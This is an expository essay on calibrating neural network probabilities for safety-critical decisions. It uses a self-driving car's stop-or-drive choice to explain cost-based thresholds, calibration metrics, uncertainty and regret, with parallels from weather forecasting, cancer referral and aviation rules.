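# Calibrating neural network probabilities for safety-critical decisions: when 0.01% and 49% call for different actions

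## What a predicted probability says and what calibration means

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the forecast events occur. If it rains on about 80 of every 100 days for which a weather service gave an 80% chance of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated. The idea comes from meteorology, but it also applies to neural networks, the models behind most current image recognition. A neural network learns from labelled examples. For each new case, it gives every possible class a *predicted probability* between 0 and 1. The classes might be "person" and "no person", or "tumour" and "no tumour".

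Calibration matters most when one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other. Suppose a car's camera detects an object that may be a person or something harmless. We can use invented figures and give a needless hard stop a harm of 1, failing to stop for a person a harm of 1,000, and correct decisions a harm of 0. If the probability of a person is 49%, driving on has an expected harm of 490 and stopping has one of 0.51, so the car should stop. If the probability is 0.01%, driving on has an expected harm of 0.1 and stopping has one of almost 1, so the car should drive on. The *action threshold*, above which the car should stop, is about 0.1%. This reasoning assumes that a person is present in about 0.01% of the cases where the network predicts 0.01%. If the true rate were 0.5%, the car should stop.

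### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a network produces numbers without upper or lower limit, and a fixed function then squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. For a yes/no question there is one such number, the *logit* z, and the function is the sigmoid:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Solving for z gives z = ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds. Even odds correspond to z = 0, and each decrease of 2.3 in z divides the odds by ten. A probability of 49% corresponds to z = −0.04, the threshold of 0.1% to −6.9, and 0.01% to −9.2. The gap between 0.01% and 0.1% is only 0.09 percentage points, but in logits it is more than fifty times as wide as the gap between 49% and 50%.

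With several classes the network produces one number zₖ for each, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, follow common usage and also call these raw outputs logits. A single zₖ is not the log-odds of its class, because adding the same constant to every zₖ leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. With two classes, the log-odds of the first class are the difference z₁ − z₂, and softmax reduces to the sigmoid of that difference. Softmax and the sigmoid turn any real numbers into values that look like probabilities, but those values may not match real-world frequencies.

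### What the most likely class leaves out

Most systems then pick the class with the highest probability and drop the rest. In the question "person or not", 0.01% loses to 99.99% and 49% loses to 51%. A car that acts only on the winner therefore drives on in both cases. (With three or more classes 49% can win, if the others share the remainder, but a person at 30% still loses to a plastic bag at 40%.)

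Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, studied semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They argue that picking the most likely class is the best rule only if every confusion is equally bad. In doubtful cases, this rule also favours classes that are frequent in the data, which people are not. Chan and colleagues kept the network the same and changed only the penalties for confusing one class with another. In the part of the street scenes where road predominates, the usual rule had a recall of 94.98% for "person" (the share of actual persons that the system labels as such) and a precision of 89.87% (the share of its "person" labels that are right). Penalties that put other road users first raised recall to 99.81% and cut precision to 41.12%. Penalties that put the passenger first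 lowered recall to 70.07%. Both sets of penalties were ad hoc, so the results don't support any particular choice, but the share of persons overlooked ranged from 0.2% to 30% with the same predicted probabilities.

### Calibration as a count of cases

Write f(X) for the probability that a network gives to an event when it sees the input X, and Y = 1 if the event occurs. Following the survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), *Classifier Calibration*, the network is calibrated if, for every value s between 0 and 1,

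P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s

If the car's network is calibrated, about 100 of every 10,000 objects it rates as 1% likely to be a person should be persons, and about one of every 10,000 it rates at 0.01%. This kind of check dates back to at least 1920. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from that year that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten groups. It rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so these forecasts were somewhat too low.

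Calibration can only be usefully judged over a group of predictions. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of a prediction at 0.7. On its own, it is off by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong, but ten such predictions are perfectly calibrated if seven are right.

With more than two classes, researchers use "calibration" to mean different things. Guo and colleagues defined it for the top class only, so that of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. *Class-by-class* calibration applies the same test to each class separately. For example, 1% of all objects given a 1% probability of "person" should be persons, whichever class ranked highest. Full calibration requires that, among objects given the same list of probabilities, every class occurs as often as its listed probability. *On the Calibration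 of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) describes the top-class version as by far the most used, and Lane found that it was still the most common three years later.

Top-class calibration is the wrong kind of calibration to measure for a rare danger. Suppose a network gives each of 10,000 objects the same three probabilities: bag 97%, shadow 2.99% and person 0.01%. If 9,700 of them are bags, 200 are shadows and 100 are people, the top class is perfectly calibrated, and a study that measured only the top class would report no error. But the predicted probability of a person is a hundred times too low, so the car drives on at 0.01% when the true probability of 1% calls for a stop.

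Top-class calibration also pools predictions regardless of which class came top, a weakness that Gupta and Ramdas (2021) identified in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*. Suppose a network is always right when it gives 90% to "clear road", but right only 80% of the time when it gives 90% to "person". It passes the test if the two predictions are equally frequent. Gupta and Ramdas propose counting separately for each predicted class. This makes the probability easier to use in a decision, but doesn't help with a danger that is hardly ever the top prediction.

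The ranking of two calibration methods can depend on whether calibration is measured for the top class only or for each class. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) cites work comparing temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, with vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately. Temperature scaling did better on top-class calibration but worse on class-by-class calibration.

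If the consequences of the car's action depend only on whether the object is a person, only the class "person" needs to be calibrated. If the consequences also differ between a cyclist, a dog and a mattress, the car has to weigh several probabilities together, which requires full calibration. Lane singles out this situation, where the right action depends on unlikely but severe outcomes, as the one in which a lack of full calibration could matter for safety. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that full calibration is hard to verify because so few cases share the same complete list of probabilities.

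### Accuracy and ranking are different things

Accuracy, the share of cases in which the top class is right, is a poor guide to calibration. If one object in 2,000 is a person, a network that never detects a person is 99.95% accurate. Guo and colleagues compared an old 5-layer network design (LeNet) with a 110-layer one (ResNet) on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, while LeNet's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. For some years afterwards, people commonly said that modern networks are overconfident. That no longer holds as a general rule. Lane cites later work in which the type of network mattered more to calibration than its size, and in which recent models, especially those without convolutions (the small sliding filters ResNet relies on), were among the best calibrated.

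*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Only the order counts, so a model can discriminate as well as its inputs permit and still give numbers that are all wrong. The opposite is possible too. Suppose that the car meets 10,000 objects. In 1,000 of them, dim upright shapes, the true probability of a person is 0.5%; the other 9,000 are certainly harmless. Five persons are to be expected, a *base rate* of 0.05%. Three networks could serve this car:

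| Network | Probability for the 1,000 dim shapes | Probability for the 9,000 harmless objects | Calibrated? | Order right? | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.5% | 0 | yes | yes | 995 |
| A tenth of the truth | 0.05% | 0 | no | yes | 5,000 |
| Always the base rate | 0.05% | 0.05% | yes | no | 5,000 |

With the true probabilities the car stops for every dim shape, 995 times needlessly, and hits nobody. With either of the other networks every number falls below the threshold of 0.1%, the car never stops, and it fails to stop for all five persons. The costs are equal but the prospects of repair are not. Multiplying the underestimates by ten, or lowering the threshold to match, makes that network as good as the truth. No such adjustment helps the base-rate network, because it gives a dim shape and an empty crisp packet the same number. It is impeccably calibrated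 and of no use to the car. (At a base rate of 0.2% it would be useless in the other direction, and the car would stop for everything.)

Any group of objects with the same predicted probability may contain some that are much more dangerous than others, and the base-rate network is an extreme case of this. Calibration depends only on the average risk in the group.

### Scoring both at once

Two scores respond to calibration and discrimination together. With yₖ = 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others, they are, for one case,

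log loss = −Σₖ yₖ ln pₖ

Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

The Brier score and log loss are both averaged over many cases, and lower is better. Many writers halve the Brier score when there are two classes. Both are strictly *proper scoring rules*, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. Log loss depends only on the probability given to the class that occurred, and it is infinite if that probability was zero. It is also a common training objective for neural networks, often called cross-entropy.

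Silva Filho and colleagues show how such a score divides into calibration loss and refinement loss. Refinement loss comes from giving the same prediction to cases that turn out differently. For the car's three networks, if five of the dim shapes are persons, the log loss summed over all 10,000 objects is 31.5 with the true probabilities, 38.5 with the tenfold underestimates and 43.0 with the base rate. Recalibration could remove the underestimating network's extra 7.0, which is all calibration loss, but not the base-rate network's extra 11.5, which is all refinement loss.

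The Brier scores of the three networks lie within half a percent of one another, yet the expected loss from the car's decisions differs by a factor of five. Each person who appears adds almost 2 to the Brier sum (almost 1 for each of the two classes), whether the prediction was 0.5% or 0.05%. When no one appears, either prediction adds almost nothing, because the squares of such small numbers are tiny. I would not take a good Brier score as evidence about small probabilities. Log loss is more sensitive here, but it doesn't account for the consequences of the car's decisions either.

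### Doubt in the scene and doubt in the model

We can also split the loss by comparing the classifier with the best possible model for the same inputs. In a ten-case example from Silva Filho and colleagues, a classifier has a Brier score of 0.71. The best possible model would still score 0.45, which is the irreducible, or *aleatoric*, part of the loss. The remaining 0.26 is *epistemic* and comes from the classifier's shortcomings. Perfect recalibration would remove 0.19 of that, leaving about 0.07 that only a better model can remove.

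The words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" also describe kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who speaks no Swahili may give each answer 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the Swahili question. For the car, if heavy rain blurs a figure, any model given that image will be uncertain. The network may also be uncertain about a person in a carnival costume merely because its training images contained no such costumes. Either kind of uncertainty can produce a predicted probability of 1%, and the number alone does not show which kind produced it.

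The difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters when the system can postpone the decision, hand it over or gather information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that it may not matter if the system must decide at once, because the expected costs are the same. The boundary between the two kinds also depends on the equipment. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so a thermal camera might settle what the ordinary camera could not.

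In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. They instead measure uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. For the car, this uncertainty is 0.1 at a probability of 0.01% and 0.51 at 49%. It peaks at almost 1 near 0.1%, where stopping and driving on have equal expected losses. Entropy, the usual general-purpose measure, peaks at 50%, where stopping is clearly the better action.

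More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although this uncertainty is often defined as the kind that more data reduces. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, describes a case with two regions of input and a hidden fact that affects outcomes in only one of them. If all the training data come from the other region, no amount of data reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation from the affected region removes it completely. Similarly, more daytime footage might not reduce uncertainty about a hazard that exists only at night. Engineers train several networks separately, as an ensemble, and read disagreement among them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Young also proves that under one form of training this disagreement shrinks to zero while the uncertainty remains, so ten networks may all give 0.01% to the same shape in the dark and all be wrong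 for the same reason.

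## Setting the probability at which to act

When the car should stop depends on what its two possible mistakes cost. A *false alarm* is a stop for something harmless, and it costs F. A *miss* is a failure to stop for a person, and it costs M. If correct decisions cost nothing and a person is present with probability p, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and driving on has one of pM. Stopping is cheaper when p is above

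p* = F / (F + M)

With F = 1 and M = 1,000 this gives the car's threshold of about 0.1%. If M rises to 100,000, the threshold falls to about 0.001%, and an object at 0.01% calls for a stop as well:

| Probability of a person | Cost of a miss | Expected cost of driving on | Expected cost of stopping | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 | almost 1 | drive on |
| 49% | 1,000 | 490 | 0.51 | stop |
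| 0.01% | 100,000 | 10 | almost 1 | stop |
| 49% | 100,000 | 49,000 | 0.51 | stop |

Both halves of the table use the same predicted probabilities. The odds at the threshold, p*/(1 − p*), equal F/M, so the threshold in logits is −ln(M/F). Each tenfold rise in M, the loss from a miss, lowers it by 2.3. Between the two halves of the table, it falls from −6.9 to −11.5.

### The same rule in three fields

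Meteorologists call this rule the cost-loss model. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, cite work on it from as early as 1922. A user pays C for protection, whether or not the bad weather comes, and loses L if it comes and they are unprotected. The user should protect when the probability of bad weather is above C/L. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the case where protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act on any forecast above 10%. C/L is the same threshold as F/(F + M). Needless protection wastes C, so F is C. Going unprotected in bad weather costs L − C more than protecting would have, so M is L − C. F + M is then L, which makes the threshold C/L.

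Doctors usually write the threshold for treatment as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who doesn't. This is the same formula as before, with H as the harm from a false alarm and B as the harm from a miss. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, added the option of a test. The doctor then needs two thresholds. She withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the higher one, and in between tests and bases her decision on the result. A car also has middle options, such as slowing down.

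The usual reference in machine learning is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which starts from a table with a cost for each combination of action and true class, including correct decisions. F is then the extra cost of acting rather than not acting when there is no danger, and M is the extra cost of not acting rather than acting when there is danger. Elkan's example of acting on the less likely class is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

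Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. His example is the cost table for a well-known set of German credit data, in which refusing a good customer costs 1, lending to a bad one costs 5, and either correct decision costs 0. Suppose a bank makes each of the two errors and each of the two correct decisions once. It earns 1 from the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, so it ends 4 down. If it had instead lent to four good customers, it would have ended 4 up. The difference is 8, but under the cost table it is 6, because the table includes the lost profit on a refused customer as a cost but omits the profit on an accepted one.

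With either way of counting, the bank should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 1/6, but the mistake changes any total over many customers. Similarly, setting the cost of correct decisions to 0 doesn't affect the car's choice between stopping and driving on, but the sums that follow include only the extra costs of wrong decisions, not the whole cost of running the fleet.

### A hundred people in a million objects

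Suppose a fleet of cars meets a million objects, each with a calibrated probability of 0.01% of being a person. About 100 of them are people. If the cars always drive on, the expected loss is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. If they always stop, they make 999,900 needless stops with a loss of 1 each, for a total of 999,900. Driving on has about a tenth of the expected loss, even though the cars fail to stop for about 100 people.

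*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) shows why the threshold works over such a series. If the predicted probabilities below the threshold add up to the number of events that occur in those cases, and the same holds above it, the predicted total loss equals the actual total loss. If the predictions are calibrated at every value, no other threshold would have given a lower total loss. In the paper's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting wet is a loss of 3, so one should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 25%.

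Anyone who finds the 100 people unacceptable disagrees with the assumed costs, since the arithmetic follows from them. A ratio of 1,000 means accepting one failure to stop for a person in order to avoid slightly more than 1,000 needless hard stops. I doubt many people would choose this ratio on reflection. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than $13 million in its cost-benefit analyses, so if every miss were fatal, one needless stop would cost over $13,000 in this example. Stopping for all million objects costs less overall once a miss costs more than 9,999 needless stops.

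The ratio also has an upper limit, because hard stops can hurt people too. Suppose one needless stop in 20,000 caused a fatal rear-end collision. Even if we counted only deaths, and every miss were fatal, a miss would be at most 20,000 times as bad as a needless stop, so the threshold could not fall below about 0.005%, however highly we valued a life. The car should still stop for an object at 0.01%, but not for one at 0.001%, because stopping would be expected to kill more people than driving on.

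Expected cost also does not reflect how much the total can vary. This hardly matters for the fleet, because if the objects are independent, the number of people among them will usually lie between 80 and 120. It matters more to someone who makes few decisions and could not survive a large loss. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) works through a month of daily warnings for a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. The expected total is lowest when the system warns on 8% of the harmless days, but to keep losses in the rare, very bad months as low as possible, it should warn on 23% of them. The gap widens as the hazard becomes rarer. A rule that considered only the worst single outcome would keep a car from ever moving, just as, in Höltgen's example, it would require a user to take an umbrella whenever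 the chance of rain was above zero.

### Thresholds that institutions use

NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, recommends urgent investigation or specialist referral for adults if at least 3% of patients with their symptoms turn out to have cancer. Few recommendations in the previous guideline covered symptoms with a risk below 5%. The new guideline's developers wanted a lower threshold to improve diagnosis, and chose 3% after considering the financial cost and clinical drawbacks of referring more people.

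By the same formula, a threshold of 3% is right if missing a cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless referral, and a threshold of 5% is right if it is 19 times as bad. NICE chose 3% without this formula, using an approach it called consensus-based and pragmatic in a reply to comments on the guideline. Patients may weigh the harms differently. Medical Xpress (2015) reported research in which people wanted a referral at a risk as low as 1%, despite the inconvenience and side effects of tests. That would make a missed cancer 99 times as bad as a needless referral.

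The exceptions fit the formula too. NICE did not apply the 3% threshold to tests that family doctors can routinely order themselves, such as blood tests and chest X-rays. A needless blood test costs less than a needless referral, so it makes sense to order one at a lower risk of cancer. Children and young people also qualify for referral below 3%, although NICE set no explicit figure for them.

NICE still uses the 3% threshold. In May 2025 it changed *Suspected cancer* so that people with at least a 3% probability of oesophageal or stomach cancer get a suspected-cancer referral instead of a direct request for endoscopy. In April 2026 it added an age limit of 60 to its advice on unexplained weight loss, because the risk reached 3% in people of that age who had lost more than 5% of their weight within six months. Applying even an exact threshold depends on uncertain estimates of the risk. The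 weight-loss estimate came from one study, and NICE rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for large aeroplanes (*14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, 2024) define an "extremely improbable" failure condition as one not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. Engineers conventionally take this to mean a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and it is the standard for failures that would be catastrophic. If 5,000 aeroplanes of one type each fly 60,000 hours, they fly 300 million hours in total, and the expected number of failures at that rate is 0.3.

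The traditional derivation of the figure starts from accident records. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million flight hours, came from failures of aircraft systems. Regulators then assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them.

This limit applies to a design, and pilots do not use it to decide whether to act. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that introduced the present definitions, also requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe caused by two failures together, when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), is voluntary, and manufacturers may show compliance in other ways.

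Probabilities of one in 10,000 per object, 3% per patient and one in a billion per flight hour cannot be compared directly because they use different units. For example, if a car meets 1,000 ambiguous objects an hour and each has a 0.01% chance of being a person, the car will meet a person among them once every ten hours on average.

### What false alarms cost

The harm from a needless stop, set at 1 here, can be anything from a spilt coffee to a collision from behind, and there is little public data to narrow it down. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. The complaints are evidence that the problem exists, but we can't use them to work out how many needless stops occurred or how much harm an average one did, because most drivers who experience one never write to a regulator.

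Bowel cancer screening in England has better figures, because the health service counts whom it tests. According to IBTimes UK's *NHS to Save Hundreds of Lives Yearly* (2026), NHS England announced in January 2026 that it would lower the amount of blood in a stool sample that triggers further tests from 120 to 80 micrograms per gram. Officials expected to find about 600 more bowel cancers a year at an early stage, an increase of 11%, and another 2,000 people with high-risk polyps. Pharmacy Business reports that about 2 in 100 people screened needed further testing under the old threshold, and that the new one should raise this to 3 in 100. Many of the extra people tested will have neither cancer nor dangerous polyps. The health service still expects to save around £32 million a year, so the extra false alarms seem to cost less than treating the cancers that would otherwise be found late,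 though this comparison leaves out the worry and discomfort of the people tested.

False alarms can also make people ignore true ones, which hospital staff call alert fatigue. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Some of these alerts were irrelevant, so an override is not always a mistake. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model, made by the software company Epic, on records from one US hospital system. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight alerted patients had the condition. Epic overhauled the model the following year, but doctors who have seen about seven false alerts for each true one may be slow to trust the new version.

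Roulston and Smith add this effect to the cost-loss model. In their version of Aesop's fable, six villagers together lose an hour's work worth $60 when they run to the shepherd boy's aid, and a wolf would kill sheep worth $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf at any probability above 10%. As many as nine in ten of his cries may then be false, but the villagers in the fable stop coming after two or three false cries.

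Suppose that the share of people who obey a warning equals the threshold at which the forecaster issues it, so that 30% obey if warnings start at a probability of 30%. Suppose also that every forecast probability between 0 and 1 is equally common and that protection costs almost nothing. If the threshold is t, the expected loss is then proportional to

1/2 − t(1 − t²)/2

It is lowest at t = 1/√3, or 58%. The standard rule would put the threshold close to zero. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office was then using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather.

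They assume the form of this relation and say that the real one is poorly understood. The benefit of a higher threshold also depends on the circumstances. In one of their cases, protection costs 1% of the loss, high probabilities are fairly common and users are only mildly intolerant of false alarms. Raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% then cuts expected costs by more than half. If high probabilities are rare and users are very intolerant, the reduction is below 5%. A car that brakes by itself doesn't rely on the driver to act on a warning, but a driver tired of needless stops may switch the system off, so the harm from a false alarm includes the hazards that are later missed.

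### Comparing models when the costs are disputed

People who disagree about the costs may still be able to agree on a model. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, proposed comparing models over a whole range of thresholds. For each threshold p*, one counts the true alarms (TP) and false alarms (FP) among n cases and calculates the net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p*/(1 − p*)

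The last factor is the odds at the threshold. As shown above, these odds equal F/M, the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the harm of a miss. Net benefit is therefore the number of true alarms per case minus F/M times the number of false alarms per case. The decision curve plots net benefit against p*. The plot also includes two policies that need no model, which are always acting and never acting. Never acting has a net benefit of zero at every threshold.

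The three networks from the earlier example illustrate this. Their net benefits are given per 10,000 objects, of which five are expected to be persons, so a perfect system would score 5.

| Threshold | Needless stops that one miss is worth | True probabilities | A tenth of the truth | Always the base rate | Stop for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4,999 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | −5.0 |
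| 0.3% | 332 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | −25.1 |

Two engineers who disagree about whether a miss is as bad as 300 needless stops or 5,000 can both choose the network with the true probabilities, because no other option beats it at any of these thresholds. They would find it harder to agree on the network whose probabilities are a tenth of the true ones, which is just as good at a threshold of 0.02% but useless at 0.1%. Poor calibration lowers net benefit wherever it changes the decision, whereas the two networks would score the same on a measure of ranking alone.

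The method still needs a sensible range of thresholds. A curve drawn from 5% to 50% would show all three networks at zero, so the engineers could not use it to compare them. At very low thresholds, the result depends on a handful of people among thousands of objects, so a few more or fewer in the test data can move the whole curve.

### Whether some probabilities are too small to count

Decision curves help when people disagree about how bad each error is, but some philosophers object to multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses in the first place. The formula sets no probability below which a risk can be ignored. The sigmoid function never gives exactly zero, so the car would stop for any object if missing it were bad enough. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However small a probability you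 give to his promise, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) concludes that we should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The naturalist Buffon had already proposed in 1777 that we ignore anything less likely than one in 10,000, which is the car's 0.01%. This was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, a risk such a man does not worry about. Monton's cut-off is far lower, around one in two quadrillion, and would never affect a decision about an object in the road. A car's designer can therefore accept his argument about the mugger and still count every probability they are likely to care about.

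A defender of expected cost can also reply that the mugger's argument works only if the stakes are unlimited. A collision has a finite cost, so the car's threshold has a minimum above zero. A cut-off also treats nearly equal risks very differently when they fall on either side of it. Suppose the car uses Buffon's cut-off of 0.01% and a miss has a cost of 100,000. At a probability of 0.0101%, the expected cost is 10.1 and the car stops. At 0.0099%, the expected cost is 9.9, but the car treats the risk as zero and drives on.

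*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) makes a more damaging objection, arguing that a cut-off either tells us to ignore risks that nobody should ignore, even the certain death of a person, or is impossible for ordinary people with limited information to apply. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one risk. If each of the million objects in the earlier example is slightly below the cut-off, a car that ignores each of them separately will almost certainly hit someone, and about 100 people in all.

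The cut-off could apply to the whole policy instead of each object. The probability of hitting at least one person would then be close to 1, and nobody would ignore it. But this requires adding up every risk that the policy creates, including those that nobody has thought of. A driver can't do that, though a manufacturer with records from a whole fleet can do some of it. The aviation rule does something similar by defining improbability over the life of all aeroplanes of a type. However, its figure of one in a billion applies to each failure condition separately, so an engineer could get ten times the allowance by describing one condition as ten.

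Fixed limits of this kind can control risk without agreement on the price of a life. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggested that members of the public should not face a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year from a hazard imposed on them for the benefit of others. Below that limit, it still asks for precautions until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove, and it treats a risk of about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Requiring these precautions addresses the complaint that a limit gives no reason to improve once it is met, but it brings costs back into the decision.

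Setting a limit on misses still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a needless stop. Suppose a regulator allows the fleet to miss no more than ten people per million objects. If the network gives every object a 0.01% probability of being a person, and that probability is accurate, about 100 of the million are people, and the cars must stop for 900,000 objects to meet the limit. They would then avoid missing 90 people but make 899,910 needless stops, or 9,999 for each person. A regulator who thinks the limit justifies those stops has accepted that a miss is at least 9,999 times as bad as a needless stop.

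## Working out how accurate a small probability must be

A threshold of 0.1% is only useful if the predicted probabilities fall on the right side of it. *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability* (Davey, 2017) quotes Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford University, on a driver who may cut into your lane. If the probability is 0.1 and the system estimates it at 0.01, "you might end up making a fatal decision". Ermon says such errors can arise because the data are incomplete, so that the estimate may have nothing to do with the real probability, or because the algorithm that reasons from the data can't handle a complicated model.

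The error Ermon describes changes the car's decision only if the threshold for stopping lies between 1% and 10%, which means that a miss is between 9 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A car that stops at 0.1% would stop at both 1% and 10%, so the error would make no difference.

### The regret of a wrong probability

*Regret* is the extra expected cost of the action taken over the best action, given the true probability. Suppose the network gives an object a probability p of being a person, and the true probability is q. Driving on then costs qM on average and stopping costs (1 − q)F. The difference is

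qM − (1 − q)F = (F + M)q − F = (F + M)(q − p*)

because p* = F/(F + M). If p and q lie on the same side of the threshold, the car takes the best action anyway and the regret is zero. If they lie on opposite sides,

regret = (F + M) × |q − p*|

The predicted probability determines only whether there is any regret. The amount depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold. With F = 1 and M = 1,000, three errors give these results:

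| Predicted | True | The car | Best action | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | drives on | stop | 9.01 |
| 1% | 0.01% | stops | drive on | 0.90 |
| 49% | 29% | stops | stop | 0 |

In the first case, driving on has an expected loss of 10, compared with 0.99 for stopping. The third error is by far the largest in percentage points, but it adds no expected loss.

The first two errors are the same size, but the underestimate does ten times as much harm. An overestimate does at most as much harm as one needless stop, while an underestimate can do as much as 1,000 of them. Overestimates may still do as much harm in total, because a car meets far more harmless objects than people.

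Since (F + M)p* equals F, the formula for the regret also reads

regret = F × |q/p* − 1|

The harm from a wrong decision therefore depends on the ratio of the true probability to the threshold. If the true probability is ten times the threshold, wrongly driving on does as much harm as nine needless stops, whether the threshold is 0.1% or 5%.

An engineer can use this to set a tolerance. If the network never underestimates a probability by more than a factor of k, the car wrongly drives on only when the true probability is below k times the threshold, so the regret is less than k − 1 needless stops. If the network never overestimates by more than a factor of k, the regret of a wrong stop is at most 1 − 1/k. For a factor of two, these limits are 1 and 0.5, which most designers could accept. For a factor of 100, they are 99 and 0.99.

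The acceptable error also depends on the prediction. The true probability can be twice a prediction of 0.05%, or ten times a prediction of 0.01%, before the best action changes. A prediction of 49% can be almost 500 times too high. In percentage points, these margins are 0.05, 0.09 and almost 49, so a requirement such as "accurate to within one percentage point" is far too loose for the first two predictions and needlessly strict for the third. Stating the requirement in logits avoids this problem, because an error by a given factor changes the logit by about the same amount for all small probabilities.

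### Why a low calibration error is not enough

The most common summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases. (Researchers usually sort the predictions into bins to calculate it.) ECE measures gaps in percentage points, which is the wrong scale for the car. Take three networks that are perfectly calibrated for "person" except in 1% of cases, where each makes one of the errors above:

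| Error in 1% of cases | ECE | Total regret per 10,000 objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% instead of 1% | 0.0001 | 901 |
| 1% instead of 0.01% | 0.0001 | 90 |
| 49% instead of 29% | 0.002 | 0 |

Anyone choosing by ECE would reject the third network, the only harmless one, because its ECE is twenty times that of either of the others.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give a similar example with larger numbers. A forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half, while the true frequencies are 20% and 80%. The ECE is 0.2, which is very high, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or above loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts wouldn't change any decisions.

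ECE sets an upper limit on regret. When an error changes the decision, the threshold lies between the predicted and true probabilities, so the true probability is at least as close to the threshold as to the prediction. The average regret from miscalibration is therefore at most (F + M) × ECE, or 1,001 × ECE for the car. An ECE of 0.01 would usually be considered good, but it allows an average regret of up to 10 per object. Stopping for everything keeps the average regret below 1 per object, so the limit is useful only when ECE is below about 0.001.

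Even then, the regret can be close to the limit. The network in the earlier example whose probabilities were a tenth of the true ones has an ECE of only 0.00045, so the limit is 0.45 per object. The actual regret is 0.40.

### Measures built for decisions

If the costs are known, the designer can calculate the average regret at the car's threshold. Often the costs are unknown, or several users with different costs rely on the same network. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that calibrated probabilities suit this situation because each user can weigh the errors in their own way. A measure of miscalibration for such a network has to account for all of these users.

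Hu and Wu proposed one, the *calibration decision loss* (CDL). They start with a single decision problem and a user who acts on the predictions as if they were true. They then replace each prediction with the frequency observed for it and calculate how much better the user would have done. For the car, this improvement is the average regret from miscalibration. CDL is the largest such improvement over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of possible actions. It is zero only if the predictions are perfectly calibrated.

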